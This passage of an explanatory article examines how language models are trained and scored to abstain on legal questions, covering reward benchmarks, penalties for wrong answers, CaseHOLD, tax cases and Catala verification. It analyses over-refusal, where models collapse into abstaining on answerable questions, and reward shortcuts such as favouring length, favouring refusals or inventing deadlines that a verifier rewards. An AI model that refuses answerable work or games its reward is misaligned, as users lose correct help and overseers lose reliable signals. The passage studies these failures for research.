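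Franzone and colleagues instead changed the data, using Ministral-8B to rewrite the short responses so that both responses in a pair had similar lengths. The model expanded correct refusals to two or three sentences explaining why the context is insufficient and what else would help. It replaced false abstentions with confident answers written without the context, and replaced bare answers like "No" with short, incomplete ones.

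### What the training achieved

The general pairs in the table come from a dataset by Xu and colleagues, who also put correct and incorrect refusals into pairs but kept the two sides of each pair close in length. None of their data is specifically legal. Each score is the share of legal pairs that a model ranked correctly, using the averaged formula.

| Training data | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
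|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| General pairs | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Original legal pairs | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| General and original legal pairs | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General and length-balanced legal pairs | 81.4% | 84.9% |

The original legal pairs barely helped, and the general pairs alone worked better for both models. Balancing the legal pairs by length produced nearly all of the improvement. After that, adding the general pairs increased the number of correct pairs by about nine for Ministral and one for Gemma.

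All rows use the same 280 pairs, 124 from the development set and 156 from the test set. The appendices describe these as the length-balanced version. But the record of computing time lists rewriting only for the training and test pairs, so it's unclear whether the researchers rewrote the development pairs too.

The scores suggest that this matters. In the run for which both figures are available, the fully trained Ministral ranked 85.0% of the 280 pairs correctly and 91.7% of the 156 test pairs. If both figures use the same scoring, it got about 95 of the 124 development pairs right, or 77%. By the same arithmetic, the untrained model got about 63% of those pairs right. Training therefore added about 35 points on the test pairs, which had certainly been through the rewriting, and about 14 on the development pairs.

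Some of the jump from 61.9% to 81.8% is therefore probably due to the balanced training pairs resembling the test data. They include hundreds of responses rewritten with the same instructions as those in the test, while the original pairs include none.

The 280 pairs also come from only about 20 questions, because the researchers split the data by question to prevent a model from meeting a test question in training. The reported 95% interval for the best Ministral run, 80.4% to 88.7%, treats every pair as independent, so it is probably too narrow.

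### What the rewriting took away

Replacing a false abstention with a confident answer fixes the length problem but changes what the pair tests. The pair used to contrast answering with wrongly refusing, and now contrasts an answer based on the passages with one that ignores them. The researchers say the rewriting preserves the original failure, which is true for the unanswerable contexts but not for these pairs.

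After this change, a refusal in the legal training data is almost always the better response, so a model could learn to prefer every refusal and rarely be wrong on that data. It could also learn to prefer whichever response mentions "the context". The instructions for the confident answers forbade any mention of the context, whereas a good refusal explains what the context lacks and a grounded answer often quotes it, so this shortcut might solve many pairs of both kinds. Nobody has shown that the models learned either shortcut, but *Reward Bias Substitution* describes this sort of problem, in which correcting one bias pushes training towards another.

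The general pairs provide a check, since they still include refusals that are wrong. On the held-out general pairs, Ministral scored as follows before training and after training on the final mix:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passages contain the answer: prefers the answer | 74.4% | 93.0% |
| Passages lack the answer: prefers the refusal | 30.0% | 78.0% |

Both figures rose, so the model did not simply learn to favour refusals. This is better evidence than the 84.9% that the model can judge abstentions, although it comes from only about 50 pairs of each kind, on general questions. A developer who wants the same evidence for law should keep some false abstentions in the data and lengthen them, so that a long, polite reply saying "the passages don't settle this" is sometimes wrong.

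Another option is to keep the same pairs and change the objective. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, divides each log-ratio in the DPO loss by the length of the response and uses a β of 5. In the earlier example, a rise of 3 over the refusal's 12 tokens becomes 0.25 per token, and a fall of 3 over the answer's 60 tokens becomes 0.05. Training then uses a per-token scale, as the averaged score does. Franzone and colleagues didn't try this, so its effect on legal refusals is unknown.

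Removing every effect of length would go too far, since a justified abstention has to be longer than a bare one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a more sensible target for maths questions, which is that length should not affect the reward when correctness is the same.

### Who decided which response was better

Experts supplied LegalRewardBench's questions and reference answers, but no lawyer checked the labels on its responses. The researchers repeated the labelling with three other language models. Rebuilding the pairs from the new labels preserved 91.7% of the preferences and reversed 1.2%. Agreement was almost perfect on whether a response had abstained, which decides most of the pairs, but much weaker on faithfulness (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

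None of this tests whether the label "unanswerable" is correct. The researchers assigned it by removing the marked passage, but Butler and Butler accept that other passages can be relevant to a question. Removing the whole numbered part of the book makes it less likely that an answer remains, but nobody checked each context for one.

A different dataset with the same name, *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,331 human-checked pairs of responses in Chinese. People with legal training wrote the criteria for a good response, a program or a model scored the candidates, and the researchers kept a pair only if a human annotator agreed with the automatic preference. In a blind recheck of 5% of the pairs, annotators agreed with each other about 80% of the time. The pairs cover tasks such as reciting statutes, predicting criminal sentences and drafting indictments, but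 abstention is not one of the five abilities tested. Showing the judging model a reference answer raised accuracy from 80.5% to 88.7% for GPT-5.2 and from 77.8% to 86.1% for Qwen3-14B. A developer who has lawyers' records of what a by-law leaves open could show them to the reward model in the same way.

Franzone and colleagues tested only whether models rank existing responses correctly, including in two tests on American law, where the gains were uneven. They did not test whether the trained models write better answers, or whether another model trained using their scores as rewards would abstain at the right times. *Abstain-R1* (2026) evaluated generated replies, including whether the explanation after a refusal is useful. A 3-billion-parameter model improved at both abstaining and explaining after reinforcement learning aimed at this behaviour.

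### Preference pairs for the park

Every abstention in LegalRewardBench concerns text missing from the prompt. Pairs about gaps in the law itself need a prompt that contains the whole by-law and a statement that there are no other sections. Without that statement, a model can't know whether the due date is in an omitted S6, and the right reply would be to ask for the rest of the by-law.

| Question | Better response | Worse responses |
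|---|---|---|
| May a pedal bicycle enter at noon? (non-application) | S2 does not prohibit it, because S1's list is complete and omits bicycles | "The by-law is unclear about bicycles"; "Prohibited, because a bicycle is a vehicle" |
| When must a driver pay the fine? (gap) | The fine is 50; S5 refers to a due date, but no section sets one | "Within 30 days"; "The text provided is insufficient" |
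| May a lorry deliver to the café at noon on a market day? (conflict) | S3 allows it, S4 forbids it, and no section ranks them | "Yes, under S3"; "No, under S4" |

A developer pairs each worse response separately with the better one. For the conflict between S3 and S4, the rejected answers should include both one-sided ones. If "Yes, under S3" were the only rejected answer, the model could learn that S4 prevails. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024) is a general precedent, and its 1,485 pairs include some that test appropriate abstention and some that test robustness to conflicts. But when two documents disagree about a fact, at least one is wrong, whereas S3 and S4 are both valid law.

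The ordered rule also needs to change. It should first test whether the response identifies the right kind of case: a definite result, a gap or a conflict. It could then check whether the response invents rules, whether it identifies the words that cause the doubt, and whether it states what the text does settle. Under this order, "the fine is 50, but no section sets a date" ranks above the curt refusal, which mentions neither the fine nor the missing date.

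A reward model trained on these pairs alone could still learn shortcuts, because the better response is usually more detailed and mentions more sections. A developer can remove these shortcuts by using the same two responses twice, the second time with a small change to the by-law that reverses the preference.

| Response A | Response B | By-law as written | Change to the by-law | After the change |
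|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 does not prohibit the bicycle, because S1's list is complete | S1's list is open, so readers can disagree about the bicycle | A | S1 says "includes" in place of "means" | B |
| The driver must pay within 14 days of the notice | The fine is 50, but no section sets a date | B | S6 sets the due date at 14 days after the notice | A |
| The delivery is prohibited, because S4 prevails over S3 | S3 and S4 conflict, and no section ranks them | B | S6 says that S4 prevails over S3 | A |

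A reward model has to use the by-law to get more than half of these pairs right. If it scores only the responses, it picks the same one both times and gets exactly half right, whatever it has learned about length, tone or refusals.

The method depends on cases that one added sentence would clearly settle. It suits gaps and conflicts better than the three-wheeled cabin, where lawyers would first have to agree that the case is unclear. LegalRewardBench contains no such pairs, so its results don't show how many a model would need, or whether training on them would do more than teach it to look for an S6.

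## How much should a wrong answer cost compared with an abstention?

A preference pair records that admitting that a statute sets no deadline is better than inventing one, but not how much better. Reinforcement learning requires a number for that difference, which determines how confident a model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining.

### When answering pays

Let a correct answer score 1, a wrong answer −*c* and an abstention *r*. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is

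*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*c*) = (1 + *c*)*p* − *c*

This is more than *r* only if

*p* > (*r* + *c*) ÷ (1 + *c*)

Suppose a user asks whether a builder's lorry may enter the park on a market day but doesn't supply the by-law. The model's best guess is "no", which has a 60% chance of being right. With *r* = 0:

| Cost of a wrong answer (*c*) | Chance needed to answer | Expected score of "no" | Better choice |
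|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | More than 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | More than 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |

A developer can get the same thresholds by rewarding abstention. With no penalty for a wrong answer (*c* = 0) and a reward of 0.75 for abstaining (*r* = 0.75), the model again does better by answering only when its chance of being right is above 0.75.

To choose *c*, the developer can compare how much each outcome harms the user. If the model abstains, the driver must phone the council, which we can count as a loss of 5. If it wrongly says that the lorry may enter, the driver pays a fine of 50. Compared with abstaining, a correct answer saves 5 and a wrong one loses 45, so *c* is 9 and the model should be more than 90% sure before it says yes. A wrong "no" only makes the drive longer, so it could have a lower *c*.

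### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Ordinary accuracy, the first row of the table, gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of 0, so any guess that might be right is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models keep making things up after developers have tried to train them not to. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

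Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may reject a method that reduces errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple safeguard on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every factual question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Over 4,326 questions, the safeguard reduced every model's errors, but it also reduced accuracy because some of the discarded answers were right. Each model would therefore score lower with the safeguard on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

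They propose stating the scoring in the question, for example that abstaining earns 75% credit, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise. They would prefer a penalty that matched the real harm of each error, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the task.

The case study only scores existing models, but *TruthRL* (2025) provides some evidence from training. When training rewarded only correct answers, abstention quickly fell almost to zero. With *c* = 1 and *r* = 0, the model kept abstaining on a meaningful share of questions. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' suggestion that rewarding only correct answers made a model worse at abstaining.

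### What happens when developers train on the rule

Models don't always learn to use the threshold that the formula gives. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave an abstention the same score as a correct answer, which puts the threshold at 1. Answering could therefore never score higher than abstaining, yet the trained Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of one set of questions and 27.5% of another. The researchers attribute this to the model keeping its confident answers, which let it earn the reward with the least change in behaviour.

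*KARL* (2026) reports that the *TruthRL* scores can also get a model stuck abstaining early in training, before it has learned which questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose *c* = 3, and a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the training questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering an easy question earns 0.6 on average, and answering a hard one earns −2.2, so the model should answer only the easy ones. But mostly the same parameters control both decisions, so the penalties on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones.

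A model that has almost stopped answering also has almost nothing to learn from. Let *P* be its probability of answering a question and *v* the log-odds of answering. In the simplest case that Che and colleagues analyse, training pushes *v* by

*P*(1 − *P*) × [(1 + *c*)*p* − *c* − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

Here *v*₀ is the starting value and β is the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. That penalty should pull *v* back towards *v*₀. But when *P* is close to 0, the whole product is also close to 0, so the penalty has little effect.

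Che and colleagues confirmed this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of trivia questions where answering every question lost points overall. Within ten updates, its median probability of answering 500 other questions that it knew well fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a comparison run that ignored the rewards from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability fell just as fast and took more than 6,000 updates to recover.

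Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can also cancel the extra penalty for wrong answers. Take eight responses to one question, seven of which abstain and earn 0. If the eighth is right, it earns 1 and its advantage is about +2.65. If it is wrong and *c* = 3, it earns −3 and its advantage is about −2.65. The two advantages are the same size, so the model learns as if *c* were 1 and the threshold were 0.5.

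The remedy that Che and colleagues propose is to make the model answer every training question and report a confidence *q*. They used the reward

2*Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *q*)²

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is smallest on average when *q* equals the true chance of being right. Without the 2*Y*, a model could gain by getting worse: one that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% averages 0.79, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 scores 1. The developer applies the threshold only after training. With this reward, the share of questions that the small model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy also rose. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they haven't shown that a model can state it reliably in words.

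### A gap is a finding

The threshold makes an unsure model abstain. But a model that has read all five sections of the park by-law, and knows there are no others, can be almost certain that nothing sets the due date. Under the scoring so far, it gets *r* for reporting this, the same as for saying "I can't tell". Raising *r* doesn't help, because that also increases the reward for refusing to say whether a car may enter at noon.

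Some methods adjust *r* for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) starts from 1 − *p*, where *p* is the estimated chance that an earlier version of the model answers that question correctly. *TIAR* (2026) uses a scale from 1, when every attempt fails, to −1, when every attempt succeeds. The by-law sets no due date for the fine, so any date a model proposes is wrong, and both methods would give a high reward for abstaining. They would give an equally high reward for abstaining on a question that the by-law does answer if the model kept getting it wrong, because a model's failure rate doesn't show whether the law has a gap or the question is too hard for the model.

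Kalai and colleagues accept that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. For statutes, a developer could give the model three actions:

- **Answer:** state a definite result.
- **Declare a gap:** state that the law needs a rule on this point and supplies none.
- **Defer:** state that it can't tell, and ask for the missing text or a better adviser.

With a cost of 3 for either kind of mistake, the rewards would be:

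| Action | The by-law gives an answer | The by-law has a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 if right, −3 if wrong | −3 |
| Declare a gap | −3 | 1 |
| Defer | 0 | 0 |

The next table applies these rewards to the due date under three prompts. The probabilities are invented but reasonable for a model that reads carefully.

| Prompt | Chance of a gap | Best deadline, and its chance of being right | Answer | Declare a gap | Defer |
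|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 to S5, and a statement that there are no other sections | 0.95 | "30 days", 0.02 | −2.92 | **0.80** | 0 |
| S1 to S5 only | 0.50 | "30 days", 0.10 | −2.60 | −1.00 | **0** |
| S1 to S5, and an S6 that sets the date at 14 days after the notice | 0.02 | "14 days", 0.97 | **0.88** | −2.92 | 0 |

The best action differs in each row. With only two actions, the model would score 0 for abstaining under both prompts, so it would not learn the difference between them.

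The amount of the fine needs its own score, since S5 settles it. A response that declares a gap about both the amount and the date would then earn 1 for the date and lose 3 for the amount. The developer may also want to penalize a false report of a gap more than an invented deadline, because a driver who believes that no deadline exists may miss a real one, whereas believing in an invented one may only lead the driver to pay early. Conflicts and unclear cases need separate declarations, because "no section covers this" is false of the café's lorry on a market day.

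Lawyers still have to label the gaps under this scheme, and the risk of collapse remains because deferring always scores 0. To apply the remedy from Che and colleagues here, a developer would train the model to give a probability for each possible answer, including "there is a gap", and apply the penalties afterwards.

### When the right holding is missing

Existing models called decision models work in roughly this way, returning a probability for each option instead of writing text. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, compared four of them with six ordinary generative models on CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 test questions from American court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding (what the court decided) removed. The model has to choose the right holding from five options.

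Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is right. In 1,670 questions he made it the correct answer by replacing the true holding with a similar one from another case. The questions concern case law, and the right holding still exists in the original opinion, so the test resembles a failed search more than a gap in a statute. But it gives "none" its own label and counts it as correct when it is true, as the three-action scheme does for gaps.

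| Model | Type | Picks a holding when none is right | Abstains when one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
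| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev was the most cautious, but its advantage over Gemini is smaller than it looks in the third column. Based on the accuracy figures, Jev chose a wrong holding in about 18% of all 5,314 questions and Gemini in about 19%. Jev did better than Gemini when the right holding was missing and slightly worse when it was there. It also abstained unnecessarily about six times as often. Jev's advantage would be larger where the right authority is missing more often than in this test (31% of questions).

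A confidence threshold needs probabilities that match how often the model is right. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence. When no holding was right, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. A penalty of *c* = 3 would have let most of these errors through if the stated confidences were close to that average. The decision models' probabilities matched their results better, and a user can adjust how often they abstain by choosing a threshold for "none". But none of the four beat Gemini at the same rate of false abstention, where pplx-decider recognised 57.7% of the questions with no right holding and Gemini recognised 62.2%.

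Demir also combined the two types of model in three ways:

- **Veto:** accept the generative model's answer unless the decision model's probability for "none" is above a threshold.
- **Agreement:** accept an answer only if both models choose it, and otherwise send the question to a person.
- **Decision model first:** use the decision model's answer if its probability is high enough, and otherwise ask the generative model.

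He scored each combination by

cost = *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

An unnecessary review is a question sent to a person even though the right holding was listed. For such questions *k* equals *c* + 1, because a wrong citation loses *c* points and also the one point a right citation would have earned. *k* = 1 is ordinary accuracy, and *k* = 10 corresponds to the driver with the 50 fine. Gemini alone gave 18.4 wrong citations and 3.0 unnecessary reviews per 100 questions. When pplx-decider also had to agree, there were 9.4 wrong citations and 12.7 unnecessary reviews.

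| *k* | Cost per 100 questions: Gemini alone | Gemini and pplx-decider must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

Requiring agreement is therefore worthwhile once a wrong citation is slightly worse than an unnecessary review. For every pair of models that Demir tested, some combination was the best choice at *k* = 5. At *k* = 10, the best combination for most pairs sent more than half of the questions to a person and kept wrong citations to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no measurement of *k* for legal research and leaves the choice to the lawyer or firm.

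Finally, Demir trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 similar questions, once to reproduce Jev's probabilities and once on the correct answers.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Picks a holding when none is right | Abstains when one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% |

The untrained model made the fewest wrong picks when no holding was right, but only because it answered "none" to most questions, including those where a holding was right. Training on Jev's probabilities reproduced Jev's caution almost exactly, without any labelled answers. Labels are usually the better choice for a developer who has them. The same arithmetic as for Jev and Gemini gives the two trained models almost the same rate of wrong citations overall, about 19% and 20%. The model that copied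 Jev would be the better choice only if *k* were above roughly 14. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Contradictory facts

No confidence threshold can help if a defect in the question doesn't lower the model's confidence. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, tested how six models respond to two kinds of defect in American tax cases. The models received the statute and the facts, and had to return the tax due, or a null value if the facts didn't determine it. The researchers started from 91 sound cases. They made 78 variants by removing a necessary number, such as a taxpayer's income, and 108 by adding a sentence that contradicted a stated fact, such as one saying that a couple "file jointly" when the case also said that they file separately.

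| Model | Abstains when a number is missing | Abstains when facts conflict | Abstains on conflicts with an extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 64.5% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 27.4% | 14.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 4.6% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.5% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.8% | 7.4% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 43.2% | 78.4% |

The first four models got 89–97% of the sound cases right to within 10%. When the facts conflicted, they returned the same figure as for the sound version in 63–76% of cases, with no sign that anything was wrong. (GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got most of the sound cases wrong, so their abstentions may reflect general uncertainty.) Sadowski and Chudziak suggest, but didn't test, that a model can't carry out a step when a number is missing, whereas when it has two contradictory values it uses one of them. The missing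 facts were all numbers and the contradictory ones were all categories, such as marital status, which could also explain part of the difference.

The extra check was a separate call in which the same model read the same case and reported only whether the facts were complete and consistent. If it reported a contradiction, the system abstained. The check lowered accuracy on the sound cases by at most 5.1 percentage points and required no training. Asking the model to solve the case three times and abstaining when the answers differed caught far fewer contradictions (11–35% for the four accurate models).

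The check was much less useful for missing facts. It reported something missing in 80% of the sound cases, often a detail that a strict reader could ask for, such as the taxpayer's age. A system that abstained whenever the check reported a missing fact would refuse most of the questions it could answer.

These contradictions are in the facts, as if a user in the park example wrote that a car entered at noon and also that it entered at 9 pm. The model should then defer and ask which is true. The conflict between S3 and S4 is in the law. Sadowski and Chudziak didn't test whether a separate check would also catch that kind of conflict, but a developer could test this with little effort by asking a model whether any two sections give opposite results before asking it for the answer.

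## Can a formal version of the statute show a model where the rules stop?

Once somebody has translated a by-law into executable code, a program can look for conflicts and gaps by running it, with no need for a language model. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) introduced a programming language for translating laws that amount to calculations. While translating the French rules on family benefits, they found a bug in the official software.

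### A general rule and its exceptions

Statutes tend to state a general rule first and its exceptions later, and Catala keeps that arrangement. Each thing that the law determines, such as whether a lorry may enter the park, has a general rule and a list of exceptions:

⟨ exceptions | condition :- result ⟩

The computer checks the exceptions first:

- If two or more exceptions apply, it reports a conflict.
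- If exactly one applies, it returns that exception's result.
- If none applies and the condition is true, it returns the general result.
- If none applies and the condition is false, it returns nothing, an outcome called "empty".

In slightly simplified Catala notation, S2 to S4 of the park by-law look like this:

```
# S2
label s2 definition entry under condition
  is_vehicle and between_8am_and_8pm
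consequence equals Prohibited

# S3
label s3 exception s2 definition entry under condition
  is_lorry and delivers_to_cafe
consequence equals Allowed

# S4
label s4 exception s2 definition entry under condition
  is_lorry and market_day
consequence equals Prohibited
```

S5 refers to a due date, so the program also needs a variable for that date, but no section supplies a definition for it.

| Question | Exceptions that apply | Is S2's condition true? | Result |
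|---|---|---|---|
| Motor car at noon | None | Yes | Prohibited |
| Café's lorry at noon, ordinary day | S3 | Yes | Allowed |
| Café's lorry at noon, market day | S3 and S4 | Yes | Conflict |
| Motor car at 9 pm | None | No | Empty |
| Pedal bicycle at noon | None | No | Empty |
| Due date of the fine | None | No definition exists | Empty |

Heydari and Leowald interpret a conflict as an ambiguity in the statute and an empty result as a gap. This is right for the market-day delivery and the due date. But it would also classify the bicycle and the car at 9 pm as gaps, although S2 doesn't prohibit them.

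### Coding what silence means

Catala partly avoids this confusion by treating yes-or-no questions differently. As Merigoux and colleagues explain, a yes-or-no variable is false unless a rule makes it true, whereas a date or an amount of money has no default. If the programmer replaces "entry" with the yes-or-no variable "prohibited", the whole rule becomes

⟨ ⟨ S3, S4 | S2's condition :- prohibited ⟩ | true :- not prohibited ⟩

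The inner rule is still empty for the bicycle, but the outer rule now returns "not prohibited". The due date is still empty, and the market-day delivery still produces a conflict. For these questions, the program now correctly distinguishes between a rule that does not apply, a gap and a conflict.

The program lets bicycles in only because the programmer chose the right variable. Had they called it "permitted", silence would have meant "not permitted", and the same by-law would have kept bicycles out. The default is a closure rule, and it doesn't suit every branch of law. If the program has a yes-or-no variable for whether payment is overdue, the answer is always "no" when there is no due date. That is correct for a driver charged with paying late, but it would also stop the town from ever claiming interest, even where a civil judge could set a date.

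The program can also report a conflict where the law has none. Suppose the programmer writes S4 as a separate rule beside S2 instead of as an exception to it. Both rules then prohibit a builder's lorry that arrives at noon on a market day, but Catala would report a conflict because it treats two exceptions as conflicting even when they give the same result (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024, *CUTECat*). A model trained on that output would learn to abstain on an easy question.

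A programmer can hide a real conflict just as easily. If S4 is marked as an exception to S3, the program returns "prohibited" for the café's lorry on market days instead of an error. *Conditional definitions and exceptions*, a page of the Catala tutorial, treats such a ranking as a legal decision. In its example, a person with a low income and several children qualifies for two different tax rates. The tutorial gives priority to the lower one, partly because it favours the taxpayer.

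The program never produces an error for the three-wheeled cabin, because somebody has to enter "yes" or "no" for whether it is a vehicle. Running the program with both answers can still show when that doubt matters. At noon the results differ, so a model should explain the disagreement. At 9 pm both results are "not prohibited", so abstaining would be a mistake. The same method works for a car that entered at an unstated hour. But the program can't identify the cabin as a doubtful case. The introduction to Catala advises caution about automating anything other than taxes and social benefits.

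### Searching for conflicts before anyone asks

Somebody testing the by-law by hand might never think of a café delivery on a market day. CUTECat, a tool built by Goutagny and colleagues, searches for such cases automatically. It runs the program on one set of facts and records the conditions that decided the result. It then reverses one condition and uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints, to find facts that fit. If the first set of facts describes a lorry delivering to the café on an ordinary day, reversing the condition about the day produces the market-day delivery, where the rules conflict.

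To test CUTECat, Goutagny and colleagues introduced 20 errors into a Catala version of the French rules on housing benefits, for example by deleting or duplicating exceptions. CUTECat found all 20, in about half a second each on average. On the original program, it generated 186,390 test cases in less than seven hours and found one real conflict, about people who share a rented bedroom with roommates. One of Catala's designers had already found this conflict by hand and asked the French authorities about it. The authorities considered the case unlikely and gave no interpretation, so it is a real example of a question on which a model should abstain.

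CUTECat also produced some impossible cases, such as overseas households in a housing zone that doesn't exist overseas. For the by-law, it might generate a case with a lorry that isn't a vehicle, which S1 rules out. A lawyer has to decide which combinations can occur before a developer uses the results as labels.

### Using the verifier as a reward

Writing these programs by hand is slow, so Heydari and Leowald propose training a language model to do it. Their system would have three parts:

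1. **Translation.** The model translates the statute into an extended version of Catala that also has types for obligation, permission and prohibition and tools for calculating dates.
2. **Checking.** A small separate program, the kernel, checks that the translation combines the right kinds of things, so that it never adds a date to a fine, for instance. It also looks for conflicts and missing results and tests general constraints.
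3. **Explanation.** The kernel records which provision produced each intermediate result, and the model turns this record into prose. A mistake in the prose can't change the result, although it could still mislead the reader.

To test a constraint such as "the tax is never negative", the kernel uses a solver to search for a case in which the tax is negative. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the constraint holds for every possible taxpayer, which testing any number of examples could not establish. Heydari and Leowald's simplest example is calculating deadlines in German law, where a month counted from 31 January ends on the last day of February and a deadline that falls on a Sunday moves to the next working day.

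During training, the model writes several translations of the same provision, and the kernel scores each one. A translation gets full credit if it passes both the kernel's type check and the worked examples, partial credit if it passes only the type check, and none if it fails the type check. GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt, then makes the better translations more probable. Where the model's results are inconsistent, lawyers would correct its translations, and their corrections would become new training data.

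Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that they haven't trained a model this way or compared their system with others. As evidence that the first step is feasible, they cite an experiment in which 88.8% of GPT-4.1's translations of French tax law were syntactically valid Catala, though a syntactically valid program can still contain the wrong rule.

### Would the reward favour an invented deadline?

One check Heydari and Leowald suggest for the kernel is "that every input produces a defined output". The park by-law has no due date, so a faithful translation fails this check, while a translation with an invented deadline passes it.

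We can work out the effect with the more detailed scoring they offer as an illustration. Suppose a faithful translation leaves the date undefined and S3 and S4 unranked, while an inventive one sets the date at 30 days and makes S4 prevail. Suppose also that the worked examples cover only questions with definite answers, such as the car at noon, and that neither translation violates a general constraint.

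| Check | Weight | Faithful | Inventive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines the right kinds of things | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Defined result and no conflict for every input | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Agrees with the worked examples | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Satisfies the general constraints | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Has the same structure as the statute | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The translation that invents a deadline gets a higher reward even though it loses the points for structure. Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, even a lead of 0.1 can push the model strongly towards inventing deadlines.

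The proposal's resampling rule could make this worse. If every translation in a group fails, the developer keeps sampling until the results vary. Where the statute has a real gap, all the faithful translations fail the check for defined results. If that is enough to fail them overall, sampling continues until the model invents a rule, and training then rewards the invention. The proposal also scores how well the program, translated back into ordinary language, matches the statute, which should expose the 30 days. But that score only changes the size of the reward, while the kernel's verdict determines whether it is positive or negative. The best protection is the lawyers who review groups with mixed results, provided they notice that S5 contains no number.

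The kernel certifies that a result follows from the translated rules, so it will accept "30 days" if the translation contains it, even if the statute doesn't. Heydari and Leowald argue that a model can't game this reward because the kernel never accepts an output it can't certify, but that rules out only errors in logic and arithmetic.

Without the check for defined results, a translation that leaves out a section could also pass, so a better solution is to make a gap one of the permitted results. The due date would then be either a date or "not set by the by-law", and the faithful translation would pass. As with the preference pairs, the worked examples should include the by-law both with and without an S6 that sets the date, so that a model can't succeed by always choosing "not set". Lawyers have to decide when "not set" is the right answer, because the verifier can only enforce their judgement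 about where the by-law stops.

### When the program misstates the statute

An invented deadline is one example of a wider objection that Heydari and Leowald call the specification gap. If the translation contains the wrong rule, the kernel will consistently certify wrong conclusions. They accept this objection and offer three ways to reduce the risk: comparing results with worked examples from legal commentary, generating very large numbers of test cases with tools like CUTECat, and printing the code beside the statute so that lawyers can review it paragraph by paragraph. They add that ordinary language models also have to interpret the rule correctly, and can invent sources or miscalculate as well.

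The Catala tutorial warns that an exception doesn't inherit the conditions of the rule it modifies, so the translator has to repeat them. If the code for S3 tested only whether a vehicle was delivering to the café and omitted the word "lorry", the program would allow a motor car bringing cakes at noon. The kernel wouldn't detect the error, and neither would worked examples that involve only lorries. CUTECat could generate the case of the car, but it would report "allowed" as the program's result, and somebody would still have to know that the by-law prohibits it. A lawyer reading S3 beside its code has the best chance of noticing the missing word, although it is much less conspicuous than an invented deadline.

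In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models translate American tax forms and their instructions, rather than statutes, into programs, with a separate function for each box on a form. They used sample tax returns as worked examples, running each program on them and having the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong value. Then they tested the finished programs on other returns, written by accountants.

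| Model | Returns entirely right after the first translation | After repairs to single boxes | After ordinary debugging of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

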